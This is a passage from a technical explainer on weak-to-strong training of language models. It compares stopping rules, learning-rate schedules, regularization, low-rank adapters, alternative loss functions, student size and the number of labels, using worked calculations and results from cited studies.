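**Agreement with the supervisor.** A student that has learned the task and none of the supervisor's errors should agree with the weak labels about as often as they are correct. In the MNIST experiments, the network was near its best at epoch 5, when it agreed with 79%, 59%, 39% and 20% of its training labels in runs where 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of them were correct. The student that Oh and colleagues trained on 20,000 labels also performed best when its agreement was close to the supervisor's accuracy.

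This suggests stopping when the student's agreement with the supervisor's labels reaches the supervisor's accuracy, if the developer has an estimate of that accuracy. Neither group tested this rule, and it can fail when the supervisor's errors are systematic. Suppose the supervisor is 80% accurate on a two-answer task. A student that agrees with 95% of the right labels and 20% of the wrong ones reaches 80% agreement overall and is 92% accurate. A student that agrees with 85% of the right labels and 60% of the wrong ones also reaches 80% agreement but is only 76% accurate.

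Agreement with the weak labels is more reliable for detecting memorization. If the student's agreement keeps rising on its training examples but not on new ones, the student is probably memorizing individual labels. Learning either the task or the supervisor's biases would raise agreement on both.

### How learning-rate decay changes the choice

Most fine-tuning runs lower the learning rate as they proceed, so the number of steps is a poor measure of how much the student has trained. In the linear calculation, the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far is a better measure. If the rate falls in a straight line from its peak to zero, a student halfway through the steps has done 75% of its training by this measure. With the common cosine schedule, which falls more slowly at first, the figure is 82%.

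Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, analyzed a steeper schedule for linear models that see each example once. The learning rate halves at regular intervals, and the number of intervals grows slowly with the length of the run. In a run of 10,000 steps, the rate halves about every 750 steps, so the whole run is equivalent to about 1,500 steps at the initial rate. Half of this training happens in the first 7.5% of the run.

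In their analysis, the student learns the patterns whose strength λ is above roughly

2 ln(N) log₂(N) / (γN)

where N is the number of steps and γ is the initial learning rate. Weaker patterns hardly change. Doubling γ halves this threshold, so the student may learn weaker patterns, including some of the supervisor's errors, in the same number of steps. A stopping point chosen at one learning rate may therefore be too late at a higher one.

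Decay also makes a promising checkpoint harder to reproduce. Suppose the best checkpoint of a 10,000-step run with linear decay comes at step 5,000. By that point, the student has done the equivalent of 3,750 steps at the peak learning rate. If the developer restarts with a 5,000-step schedule, the rate will fall to zero twice as fast, and the student will do the equivalent of only 2,500. To match the original checkpoint, the new run should last about 7,500 steps. More generally, if the best checkpoint comes after a fraction s of the original run, the new run should be about 2s − s² times as long as the original.

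This conversion treats the student's features as fixed and ignores random variation between batches. That variation matters more at a high learning rate, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run may score a little worse than one from a completed shorter run with the same amount of training. The developer should test the model from the new run on trusted labels before using it.

Decaying the learning rate does not by itself prevent memorization either. When Baygorrea and Gomes switched from a constant rate to a cosine schedule, the network fitted at least 99.9% of its training labels, including the wrong ones, in 75% of runs, compared with none at the constant rate. On average, its final accuracy was still about 38 points below its best, compared with 40 before the switch. In the constant-rate runs, accuracy peaked by about epoch 6 of 200, when a cosine schedule would barely have lowered the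 rate, so the comparison does not test stopping late in the decay, when a fine-tuned student might be near its best.

A falling learning rate can also make the stopping rules that need no trusted labels less reliable. As the rate approaches zero, the training loss levels off and the student's predictions stop changing, regardless of what the student has learned. The developer can reduce this problem by measuring after equal increases in the summed learning rate instead of after equal numbers of steps.

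## Choosing regularization and the loss function

A developer can also limit what the student learns by changing the loss or restricting how training can change the model. Most of these methods make individual labels harder to fit, so they work mainly against random errors. Two of them, the confidence loss and early-learning regularization, use the student's predictions to reduce the influence of the supervisor's labels, which helps only if those predictions are better than the labels.

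### Weight decay

Weight decay discourages large weights. In a linear model with squared loss it amounts to ridge regression, which minimizes

average squared difference from the labels + c × (sum of squared weights)

where c is the strength of the penalty.

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyzes a supervisor and a student that both use ridge regression. The supervisor learns from correct answers with random noise added, then labels new examples for the student. The best penalty for the supervisor is σ²d/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of features and n is the number of examples the supervisor trains on. A supervisor with a weaker penalty fits some of the noise, and the student's penalty can reduce the resulting error. If the supervisor's penalty is at or above the best value, the student cannot outperform the supervisor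 with any penalty.

Suppose there are 500 features, the supervisor trains on 2,000 examples, and the noise has variance 1. The best penalty is then 0.25. A supervisor with no penalty has a squared error of about 1/3, on a scale where the true weights have a squared length of 1. If the student has a very large number of labels, ridge regression simply divides the supervisor's weights by 1 + c. This shrinks the signal as well as the error:

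student's squared error = (c/(1 + c))² + (1/3)/(1 + c)²

| Student's penalty c | Squared error from lost signal | Squared error copied from the supervisor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1/3 | 0.063 | 0.188 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 0.021 | 0.583 |

The best total, 0.25, is close to the 0.236 that a supervisor with the best penalty would reach. At c = 1 the penalty's harm cancels its benefit, and at c = 3 the student is much worse than its supervisor. If the student has only 2,000 labels, Moniri and Hassani's formula gives a lowest error of about 0.26, and the penalty starts to do harm at 0.75. A student with fewer labels than features misses part of the signal even without a penalty. It may need a penalty within a certain range to outperform its supervisor, and it can't outperform some supervisors at any penalty.

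As with early stopping, this gain would disappear if the student were choosing between two answers, because dividing every weight by the same number doesn't change which answer the student chooses.

Ridge regression is more useful when the signal and the error differ in strength. In the earlier linear calculation, each pattern had a strength λ, and ridge regression learns a fraction λ/(λ + c) of it. With c = 0.2, the student learns 83% of a signal with λ = 1 and 20% of an error with λ = 0.05. But it also learns only 20% of any rare part of the task with λ = 0.05. If the error has λ = 1, like a preference for long answers, the student learns 83% of the error.

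Moniri and Hassani also studied a penalty that barely restricts the student in one direction, representing something it learned in pretraining. If that direction is close enough to the true rule, the student can outperform even a supervisor with the best penalty. By the same logic, the penalty would do little to protect a student whose pretraining made the supervisor's bias easy to express.

Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) in weak-to-strong training and found no significant improvement, although they did not tune either method fully. Weight decay may not have helped because it barely changes the weights in a short fine-tuning run. AdamW, a common optimizer, multiplies each weight by 1 − (learning rate × decay) at every step. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, this shrinks the weights by only 0.1%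 over 1,000 steps. A much stronger decay would pull the weights toward zero and could erase what the student learned in pretraining.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

new weights = W + BA

If W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the rank. A 768 × 768 matrix, the size used in BERT, has 589,824 entries, but a rank-8 adapter for it has only 12,288.

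Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, proved that a rank-r update to one d × k matrix cannot produce every possible set of labels for more than r(d + k − r) examples. For a 768 × 768 BERT matrix at rank 8, the limit is 12,224 examples. This limit is too high to rule out memorization in most fine-tuned language models. For example, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* fine-tuned Llama-2 on 10,000 reviews, using rank-32 adapters on seven matrices in every layer. The limit for just one of the model's 4,096 × 4,096 matrices is 261,120 examples.

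Steele also derived a best rank, which balances the ability to learn the task against the tendency to fit noise. It is proportional to

(n / (d(1 + η)))^(1/(2a + 1))

where n is the number of examples, η is the share of wrong labels, and a describes how easily a low-rank update can capture the task. The best rank falls as η rises, but slowly. With a = 1, going from no wrong labels to 40% lowers it by only 11%, so a developer who suspects noisy labels has little reason to change the rank much on that account. In a test on news topics with 30% random errors, the best of six ranks from 2 to 64 was about 8.

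#### Where adapters help

*Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning of BERT on rating movie reviews on a five-point scale and sorting customers' banking questions into 77 categories. The table gives the best test accuracy during training and the average over the last few epochs.

| Task and type of error | Wrong labels | Full fine-tuning: best | Full fine-tuning: last epochs | LoRA: best | LoRA: last epochs |
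|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, random | 20% | 51.3% | 47.0% | 52.0% | 49.5% |
| Reviews, random | 40% | 50.6% | 42.9% | 50.2% | 47.5% |
| Reviews, random | 60% | 47.9% | 35.5% | 48.2% | 46.1% |
| Banking, random | 60% | 78.2% | 58.5% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
| Reviews, dependent on the input | 40% | 49.0% | 43.9% | 49.1% | 46.9% |
| Reviews, dependent on the input | 60% | 44.8% | 38.9% | 44.2% | 39.8% |

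On the movie reviews, LoRA's best accuracy was always within a percentage point of full fine-tuning's. LoRA mainly helped by losing less accuracy after that peak, so a developer who already stops training at the right time would gain little from it. On the banking questions with 60% random errors, LoRA's best accuracy was also higher than full fine-tuning's.

LoRA's advantage nearly disappeared when many errors depended on the input. With 60% of the review labels wrong, LoRA finished 10.6 points ahead when the errors were random, but only 0.9 points ahead when they depended on the review.

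Limiting the rank of the update makes it harder for a student to fit individual wrong labels, but does little to stop it from imitating a simple systematic error. Memorizing thousands of unrelated exceptions takes many separate changes to the model, while learning a bias may take only one. For example, if the student already represents answer length as a direction in its internal features, a rank-1 update can make it prefer long answers.

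When Kim and colleagues added wrong labels, LoRA also fitted the correctly labeled examples less well. On the banking questions, with 40% of labels wrong in a way that depended on the true category, LoRA's best accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 66.9% for full fine-tuning.

LoRA shows no clear benefit in shorter runs. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, GPT-2 trained with 40% of sentiment labels flipped reached 75.5% with full fine-tuning and 73.9% with LoRA, a difference that chance could easily produce with 1,000 test reviews. Burns and colleagues found no improvement from LoRA at any rank they tried. Their language-task runs lasted two epochs and the GPT-2 runs lasted three, which may be too short to reach the late decline that LoRA reduces.

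### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues had much more success with a loss that lets the student disagree with its supervisor. It replaces the weak label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The student then trains on this target with the usual cross-entropy loss.

Suppose the supervisor gives the correct answer a probability of 20% and the student gives it 90%. In ordinary training, the target is 0.2, so the update lowers the student's probability with a strength of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, and the strength falls to 0.1, so the student keeps its answer and becomes only slightly less confident.

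Two details matter in practice:

- **The threshold.** The student's predictions are not rounded at 0.5. Instead, the threshold moves so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". This keeps the student from drifting toward the same answer for everything, but it assumes that half of the correct answers really are "yes". If only 10% are, a batch of 32 contains about 3, and the rule would turn about 13 correct "no" answers into "yes". The developer should then set the share from the supervisor's predictions.
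- **The warm-up.** The weight α rises from zero to its maximum over the first 20% of training, so the student learns what the task is before it starts to rely on its own answers. The maximum was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.80. Students also agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than the labels it had trained on.

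#### When the student's own answers are wrong

The same mechanism can reinforce the student's mistakes. If the supervisor assigns 80% probability to the correct answer and the student assigns it 30%, the target with α = 0.75 is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2. This is below the student's 30%, so training makes the student less likely to give the correct answer, even though the supervisor was right.

Once α exceeds 0.5, an example's label alone can't overturn the student's answer on that example. With a maximum α of 0.75, this happens about 13% of the way through training. The student's answer can still change because of what it learns from other examples or because the threshold moves, but its answers at that point matter a lot.

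Suppose the student is right on 80% of examples, the supervisor is right on 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The student is right and the supervisor wrong on 24% of examples (0.8 × 0.3), and the reverse happens on 14% (0.2 × 0.7), so favoring the student's answers when the two disagree helps more often than it hurts. If the student is right on 70% and the supervisor on 75%, the figures are 17.5% and 22.5%, and favoring the student does harm. This probably explains why the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was not much larger than its supervisor.

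If a student learns the supervisor's bias during the warm-up, the confidence loss will also reinforce that bias. When Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's opinion into every prompt, the average PGR with the confidence loss was 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

The confidence loss helped less in later experiments on preference data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* compared several losses on two datasets, with six pairs of GPT-2 or Qwen models on each. On HH-RLHF, where student accuracy was about 66% to 71%, the confidence loss beat cross-entropy for all six pairs, but by at most 1.7 points. On CAI-Harmless, where accuracy was above 92%, it did better for only one pair.

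Burns and colleagues also tried simpler losses that reward any prediction far from 50%, but these generally did less well in fine-tuning. Another version used a target proportional to the product of the supervisor's and student's probabilities. It improved on ordinary training in two tasks but did much worse than the main confidence loss. However, it needs no threshold across a batch, so developers might be able to adapt it to generated text.

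### Early-learning regularization

Early-learning regularization also uses the student's predictions, but it averages them over time. For each training example, the method stores a target t, which it updates whenever the student sees that example again:

new t = b × old t + (1 − b) × current prediction

With b = 0.9, three passes with a changed prediction replace only 27% of the average, so the target still mostly reflects what the student predicted before it began to memorize.

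The loss is

cross-entropy + w × log(1 − p·t)

where p is the student's prediction, w is the weight of the added term, and p·t is the sum over all answers of the two probabilities multiplied together. The second term falls as the student's prediction and its stored target agree more strongly.

Suppose a task has two possible answers, and p and t both give the correct one 90%, but the label is wrong. Cross-entropy pushes the student toward the wrong answer with a strength of 0.9. When p and t are equal, the added term pushes toward the student's preferred answer with a strength of w(p − 0.5). With w = 3 this is 1.2, so the net push is toward the correct answer. If p and t are only 60%, the added term pushes with a strength of 0.3 and the label with 0.6, so the net push is toward the wrong answer. The method therefore protects answers that the student was already confident about.

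The added term also keeps correct labels contributing to the gradient after the student has learned to predict them, when they would otherwise contribute little.

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the method raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.9% to 89.2% with 40% random errors, and from 53.8% to 73.9% with 80%. When 40% of labels were wrong in a way that depended on the true class, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 90.1%. The gain was smaller on Clothing1M, where accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.9%. That dataset contains a million shopping photographs labeled from the text around them, and an estimated 38.5% of the labels are wrong.

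In language-model fine-tuning, a student that sees each example only once can't build up an average of its predictions for that example. A developer could instead take the targets from an earlier checkpoint, or from a copy of the model whose weights are a running average of the student's. Liu and colleagues used such a copy in a stronger version of their method. But Burns and colleagues saw no improvement when they averaged the weights of their students, so the success of weight averaging with images may not carry over to language models.

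Early-learning regularization has the same weakness as the confidence loss. If the student learns the supervisor's bias from the start, the stored targets will contain that bias and help preserve it.

### Label smoothing and noise-tolerant losses

Label smoothing makes every label less certain. With K possible answers and a smoothing strength of s, the new target is

(1 − s) × label + s/K

For two answers and s = 0.1, a label of 1 becomes 0.95 and a label of 0 becomes 0.05. This stops the student from becoming fully confident in any label, but barely reduces the effect of a wrong one. If the student gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, a wrong label pushes that probability down with a strength of 0.85 instead of 0.90.

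Steele tested label smoothing on DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, with 30% random label errors. On news topics, accuracy was 91.66% with smoothing and 91.53% without it. On movie reviews, it was 87.97% with smoothing and 88.01% without it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the results show no clear effect. Smoothing is even less likely to help when the supervisor already supplies probabilities, and too much of it would hide the difference between confident and doubtful labels.

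Other losses give less weight to labels that the student finds unlikely. Generalized cross-entropy is one example:

(1 − p^q)/q

Here p is the student's probability for the labeled answer, and q is between 0 and 1. As q approaches zero, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. With two possible answers, each label's gradient with respect to the student's logits is p^q times its size under cross-entropy. With q = 0.7, a label to which the student gives 10% probability has a gradient of size 0.18 instead of 0.90.

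The loss treats surprising labels this way whether they are correct or wrong, so it can slow learning on rare or difficult cases, where the student most needs supervision.

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, generalized cross-entropy raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.9% to 87.1% with 40% random errors, but lowered it from 80.1% to 76.7% when the same share of errors depended on the true class. Burns and colleagues found that it did not improve on ordinary cross-entropy in weak-to-strong training. A real supervisor's mistakes often follow patterns, and the student may learn to assign those wrong labels fairly high probability, so generalized cross-entropy would not give them less weight.

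### Reverse cross-entropy and reverse KL

Cross-entropy and reverse cross-entropy differ in which probability goes inside the logarithm. Let y be the supervisor's probability for an answer and p the student's:

- Cross-entropy: −Σ y log p
- Reverse cross-entropy: −Σ p log y
- Reverse KL: Σ p log(p/y)

The sums run over all possible answers. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The forward version, Σ y log(y/p), trains the student exactly as cross-entropy does, because the two losses differ only by a term that depends on the label, not on the student's output. Reverse KL differs from reverse cross-entropy by a term that rewards the student for staying uncertain.

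For two answers, let y and p be the probabilities for the wrong one. The three losses push the student toward it with these strengths:

- Cross-entropy: y − p
- Reverse cross-entropy: p(1 − p) × log(y/(1 − y))
- Reverse KL: p(1 − p) × [log(y/(1 − y)) − log(p/(1 − p))]

The table compares them with generalized cross-entropy at q = 0.7, which here treats the supervisor's preferred answer as certain.

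| Supervisor's probability for the wrong answer | Student's probability for it | Cross-entropy | Generalized cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 0.49 | 0.31 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 99% | 10% | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.23 |

Either reverse loss is much safer than cross-entropy when the student already strongly favors the correct answer. But when the student is undecided, a confident wrong label pushes it more than twice as hard under a reverse loss as under cross-entropy. The reverse losses also give little weight to a doubtful label when the student is confident.

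With the reverse losses, one confident mistake can outweigh many correct labels. Suppose twelve examples look the same to the student, and the supervisor assigns the correct answer a probability of 60% on eleven of them and 1% on the twelfth. With cross-entropy, the student learns the average, about 55%, and answers correctly. The reverse losses add up the logarithms of the odds. The eleven correct labels contribute 11 × 0.405 = 4.46 and the wrong one contributes −4.60, so the student chooses the wrong answer. Reverse cross-entropy makes it as confident as possible in that answer, while reverse KL leaves it near 50%. A label of exactly 0 or 1 would have infinite weight, so the developer must first limit the supervisor's probabilities to a range such as 1% to 99%.

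The reverse losses are therefore best suited to a supervisor that is often unsure but rarely both confident and wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* tested unsure supervisors by moving all the weak labels toward 50% without changing which answer they favored. Accuracy fell quickly with cross-entropy, because the prediction that minimizes the loss on a 50.05% label is 50.05%. Accuracy stayed high with reverse cross-entropy even when the labels were almost uninformative, because the prediction that minimizes that loss is always full confidence in the favored answer.

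On unaltered labels, reverse cross-entropy beat cross-entropy for all six pairs of models on HH-RLHF, by 0.2 to 1.4 points, but did worse for five of the six on CAI-Harmless. The researchers then combined the two, using reverse cross-entropy for the supervisor's least confident labels and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. This mixture beat cross-entropy for all twelve pairs, by 0.03 to 3.2 points, and beat the confidence loss for eleven. Eight of the twelve gains over cross-entropy were below half a point, so some could disappear with a different random seed. The mixture is still consistent with the calculation above, because it avoids using reverse cross-entropy on the labels that could do the most damage.

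There is less evidence for reverse KL. The same work cites experiments by Yao and colleagues in 2025 that favored it because it is mode-seeking, which means the student tends to concentrate its probability on one likely answer instead of spreading it over several. This could help when a task has many possible answers and the supervisor splits its probability between a good one and several bad ones. But if the supervisor's most likely answer is wrong, the student may concentrate on that one.

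### An order for trying these methods

A developer should change one setting at a time, run each setting with several random seeds, and compare the results on the same trusted labels. The order below starts with the methods that need the fewest resources and are least likely to do harm.

1. **Start with ordinary cross-entropy and a well-chosen stopping point.** Keep the supervisor's probabilities if they are available. Measure how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student repeats on training examples and on new ones.
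2. **If the student memorizes individual labels, try a low-rank adapter.** A rank of about 8 is a reasonable start. Compare it with full fine-tuning at each one's best stopping point, and check rare categories separately. If the run lasts only an epoch or two, expect little difference.
3. **If many of the supervisor's labels are close to 50%, try the mixture of cross-entropy and reverse cross-entropy.** It needs no extra model and doesn't depend on the student's early answers. First check on the trusted labels that the supervisor's confident answers are usually right.
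4. **If the student is clearly better than its supervisor, try the confidence loss.** Before adding it, train briefly on the weak labels and look at the trusted examples on which the two disagree. The student should be right on well over half of them. Start with a maximum α of 0.5, and raise it only if accuracy improves.
5. **If training must last many epochs, try early-learning regularization.** It has strong results with images, but there is little evidence yet for weak-to-strong training of language models. Generalized cross-entropy is simpler, but a riskier choice when errors follow a pattern.
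6. **Leave label smoothing and stronger weight decay until last.** Neither has shown a clear benefit for fine-tuned language models. Weight decay may be more useful when the student predicts a number than when it chooses between answers.

If the student still repeats the supervisor's mistakes on new examples, a stronger penalty is unlikely to help. The developer should then look for a way to correct the labels.

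## Choosing the student's size and the number of labels

In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students usually copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, even though a larger network can memorize more labels. One likely reason is that a larger student has also learned more in pretraining. Students from very early pretraining checkpoints, by contrast, did not outperform their supervisors at all. But size did not help equally on every task, and its effect depends on how many weak labels the student trains on.

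### Results by student size

The largest models in these experiments used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. With ordinary training, the share of the gap that students recovered followed a different trend on each task.

| Task | PGR | Trend as the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| Language classification | above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | rises |
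| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when supervisor and student are close in size | falls |
| ChatGPT preference data | usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | roughly flat |

PGR can fall even when the student gets no worse, as in the image-recognition experiment described earlier. On chess with the smallest supervisors, larger students were about as accurate as smaller ones, but the ceiling rose, so PGR fell. A developer choosing between students should therefore compare their accuracy, not PGR.

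On chess puzzles, some large students did worse after training on a much weaker supervisor's labels than they did with no fine-tuning. They had seen many games by good players in pretraining, so they could already solve some puzzles.

The chess and language experiments differed in three ways that could each have affected the trend, so it is hard to say why their results differed. The chess student had to produce a move and was trained for five epochs on only the supervisor's preferred moves. The language student chose between two answers and was trained for two epochs on the supervisor's probabilities.

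#### Copied mistakes

Burns and colleagues also measured how often students agreed with their supervisors on test examples. On the language tasks, larger students agreed less with the supervisor's wrong answers, even without early stopping. On chess and preference data, overall agreement also fell as students got larger.

On a task with two possible answers, a student that rejects the supervisor's wrong answer must give the right one. A chess position has many legal moves, so a student can reject the supervisor's bad move and play another bad one. This may partly explain why less agreement with the supervisor did not lead to a higher PGR on chess.

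The researchers suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the mistakes of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. They cite a related 2021 study by Stanton and colleagues, which found that networks often fail to match another network's predictions even when they have enough capacity. A small model's mistakes come from gaps in its knowledge, and a larger model may have no simple feature that predicts where those gaps are.

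If that explanation is right, the trend could weaken or reverse when people provide the labels, because a larger language model is probably better at predicting human mistakes. These experiments can't show whether this happens, because all their supervisors were models or artificial.

### Training through intermediate sizes

On chess, students recovered much more of the gap when they were only slightly larger than their supervisors. Burns and colleagues therefore tried replacing one large step with three smaller ones, a method called bootstrapping. The supervisor labeled puzzles for a slightly larger model, which labeled new puzzles for a still larger one, which in turn labeled puzzles for the final student.

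Suppose the supervisor solves 40% of puzzles, and three successively larger models have ceilings of 50%, 60% and 70%. If the largest model learns directly from the supervisor with a PGR of 0.1, it reaches 43%. If each small step has a PGR of 0.4, the results are:

- First student: 40 + 0.4 × (50 − 40) = 44%
- Second student: 44 + 0.4 × (60 − 44) = 50.4%
- Final student: 50.4 + 0.4 × (70 − 50.4) = 58.2%

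Measured from the original supervisor, the final PGR is about 0.61.

The chain can also do worse than direct training. If the direct step had a PGR of 0.5 and each small step had a PGR of 0.2, direct training would reach 55% and the chain would reach 50.5%. Small steps are therefore most useful when the PGR falls sharply as the gap widens, as it did on chess.

In the chess experiments, bootstrapping improved the results, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of leveling off. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping produced small gains on the language tasks and none on the preference data.

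Bootstrapping also needs more data. Each step used a new set of 50,000 puzzles, so three steps required 150,000. It probably does little to correct a systematic error that every model in the chain can easily represent, because once the first student has copied the error, its labels for the next student will contain it too.

### Models large enough to fit every label

When training continues until the student fits its labels, accuracy can vary irregularly with the student's size. A small network cannot fit all the wrong labels, so it has to rely on patterns that many examples share. At the interpolation threshold, the network is just large enough to fit every label, and its accuracy on new examples is often poor. Beyond that size, accuracy can improve again. This pattern is called double descent because the test error falls, rises and then falls again as the network gets larger. In 2019, Nakkiran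 and colleagues found it in deep image networks, and it was especially clear when some labels were wrong.

Linear regression shows why the threshold is so harmful. Suppose there are n labels with random noise of variance σ², and d independent features of equal strength. If several solutions fit the labels exactly, training chooses the one with the smallest weights. The expected squared error that the noise causes on new examples is

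σ²d / (n − d − 1) when there are fewer features than labels

σ²n / (d − n − 1) when there are more features than labels

With 1,000 labels and a noise variance of 1, this gives:

| Features | Squared error caused by noise |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 |
| 900 | 9.1 |
| 990 | 110 |
| 1,010 | 111 |
| 1,100 | 10.1 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 |

With about 1,000 features, the model has essentially only one way to fit all the labels, and it usually requires very large weights. With 10,000 features, the model has many ways to fit them and can spread each exception over thousands of small weights that hardly affect other examples.

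With 10,000 equally strong features and 1,000 labels, a model protected in this way also misses about 90% of the signal. Being very large helps only if the features that matter for the task are much stronger than the rest, which good pretraining should provide.

#### Larger networks in modular arithmetic

Liu and Lu repeatedly saw double descent in their networks for modular addition, the task on which networks fitted wrong labels first. They varied the width from 17 to 4,097 hidden neurons and trained for 200,000 epochs. Once a network was large enough to fit all its training labels, making it wider generally improved its accuracy on new problems or left it unchanged. The pattern held for several optimizers, noise levels and arithmetic operations.

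Stronger weight decay moved the threshold to larger networks, so increasing weight decay can push a student that was safely past the threshold back toward it. This can also be useful, because the smaller networks, which could not fit every label, often gave the correct answer to mislabeled training problems.

A wide network appears to have room for both the rule and the exceptions. Liu and Lu ranked the neurons by how strongly each could affect the output. They then looked for the group of strongest neurons that gave the best accuracy on new problems, and for the smallest group of weak neurons that could still reproduce the wrong labels. In wide enough networks, the two groups did not overlap. However, removing the weaker neurons improved accuracy much less than filtering the whole network's weights did, so the separation was incomplete.

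Widening the network did not always help. With two of the activation functions (the rules that turn a neuron's input into its output), accuracy stopped improving at a certain width. Some designs could not fit all the wrong labels at any width. One such network ignored the order of the two numbers, so it could not store different answers for 5 + 8 and 8 + 5. In such cases, Liu and Lu suggest that tuning the regularization may be more useful than adding neurons.

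These results describe networks trained for a very long time on random errors. Fine-tuning a language model for one or two epochs usually ends before the model fits every label, so a developer is unlikely to see a sharp threshold.

#### Benign overfitting

Benign overfitting is when a model fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still does well on new examples. One example is the networks that told cats from dogs after memorizing random labels for automobiles. In weak-to-strong training, the wrong labels usually depend on the input, so it is less clear that a student could fit them all and still do well on new examples.

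*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proved that it can. The supervisor and student are both linear classifiers that fit every label with the smallest possible weights. Each has a few strong features and a huge number of weak ones. The supervisor's features are a subset of the student's, so the student could copy the supervisor exactly. But the feature that determines the correct answer stands out more clearly for the student than for the supervisor.

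One of their examples gives a sense of the proportions. With 1,000 correct labels, the supervisor would have about 16 strong features among 16,000. The student would have about 250 among a billion. As these numbers grow together, the supervisor's accuracy approaches guessing, at 50%. The student's accuracy approaches either 50% or 100%, depending on how many weak labels it has. In this example, the change comes when the number of weak labels grows faster than the 1.1th power of the number of correct ones, which corresponds to roughly 2,000 labels here. (The theorem describes a limit, so it does not give an exact threshold for any finite number.)

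The accuracy depends on how much of the correct signal survives both rounds of training. If λ is the ratio of surviving signal to everything else in the student's score (unrelated to the λ used earlier for learning speed), then

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(λ)/π

A ratio of 0.1 gives 53% accuracy, a ratio of 1 gives 75%, and a ratio of 10 gives 97%. Each weak label contains very little signal, but all the labels share it. The supervisor's mistakes are spread over thousands of weak features, and the student has too few labels to learn them.

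The theorem covers only a limited range of label counts. Wu and Sahai expect, but have not proved, that the student will imitate its supervisor once labels far outnumber features, and that this will happen with fewer labels if the supervisor's mistakes follow a feature of intermediate strength for the student. A preference for long answers could well be such a feature, in which case fitting all the labels would not be benign.

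### How many weak labels to use

Weak labels are usually cheap, especially when a model provides them, so a developer can often collect many. More labels help average out random errors, but the error doesn't always fall steadily as labels are added. In the regression above, a model with 2,000 features has a noise error of 1.0 with 1,000 labels, 19.2 with 1,900 and 1.0 again with 4,000. The first 900 added labels raise the error because they bring the model close to the threshold. Stopping training early or using a suitable penalty can remove most of this peak.

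Imitation is a more lasting problem. For example, the student Oh and colleagues trained on 20,000 labels reached nearly perfect accuracy and then lost some of it. Research on distillation, in which one model learns from another's output probabilities, covers training with far more data.

#### Evidence from distillation

*Distillation Scaling Laws* covers language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. In the runs that varied the amount of data most widely, students trained on 8 billion to 512 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with a smaller teacher's probabilities as their only targets. As the amount of data increased, the students first outperformed their teacher and then lost that advantage.

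The researchers' explanation is that a larger student can represent everything the smaller teacher computes, so if it sees the teacher's outputs on enough different text, it will eventually reproduce them everywhere. This explains why the student's advantage disappears, but not why it had one.

A developer cannot use their scaling law to find the best number of tokens. It expresses the student's loss as the teacher's loss plus a positive amount, so under it a student never beats its teacher. It also describes pretraining on full probabilities, so its token counts are of little help in deciding how many yes-or-no labels a fine-tuned model can use safely.

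The form of the labels also affected calibration. Training students with 198 million parameters on more tokens improved their calibration when the targets were the teacher's full probabilities. When the targets were only the teacher's most likely token, the students were overconfident, and more tokens made their calibration worse. This is another reason to keep a supervisor's probabilities when they are available.

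Mixing in correct data can make a weak teacher useful for longer. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, pretrained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. Its loss combined the actual next token in the text with a teacher's predicted probabilities. They tried 24 teachers, with several weightings of the two targets for each, and compared the results with those of the same student trained on text alone.

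A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters trained on only 30 billion tokens raised the student's average score on downstream tests by 1.3%, but made it slightly worse at predicting text. The same teacher trained on 50 billion tokens improved downstream scores by 0.7% and prediction of unfamiliar kinds of text by 1.6%. The two weakest teachers made the student worse on every measure. For weak teachers, the best weighting usually gave the teacher only 20% of the loss, the smallest share Lu and Liu tested. Training on the teacher's probabilities alone was generally worse than using a mixed loss.

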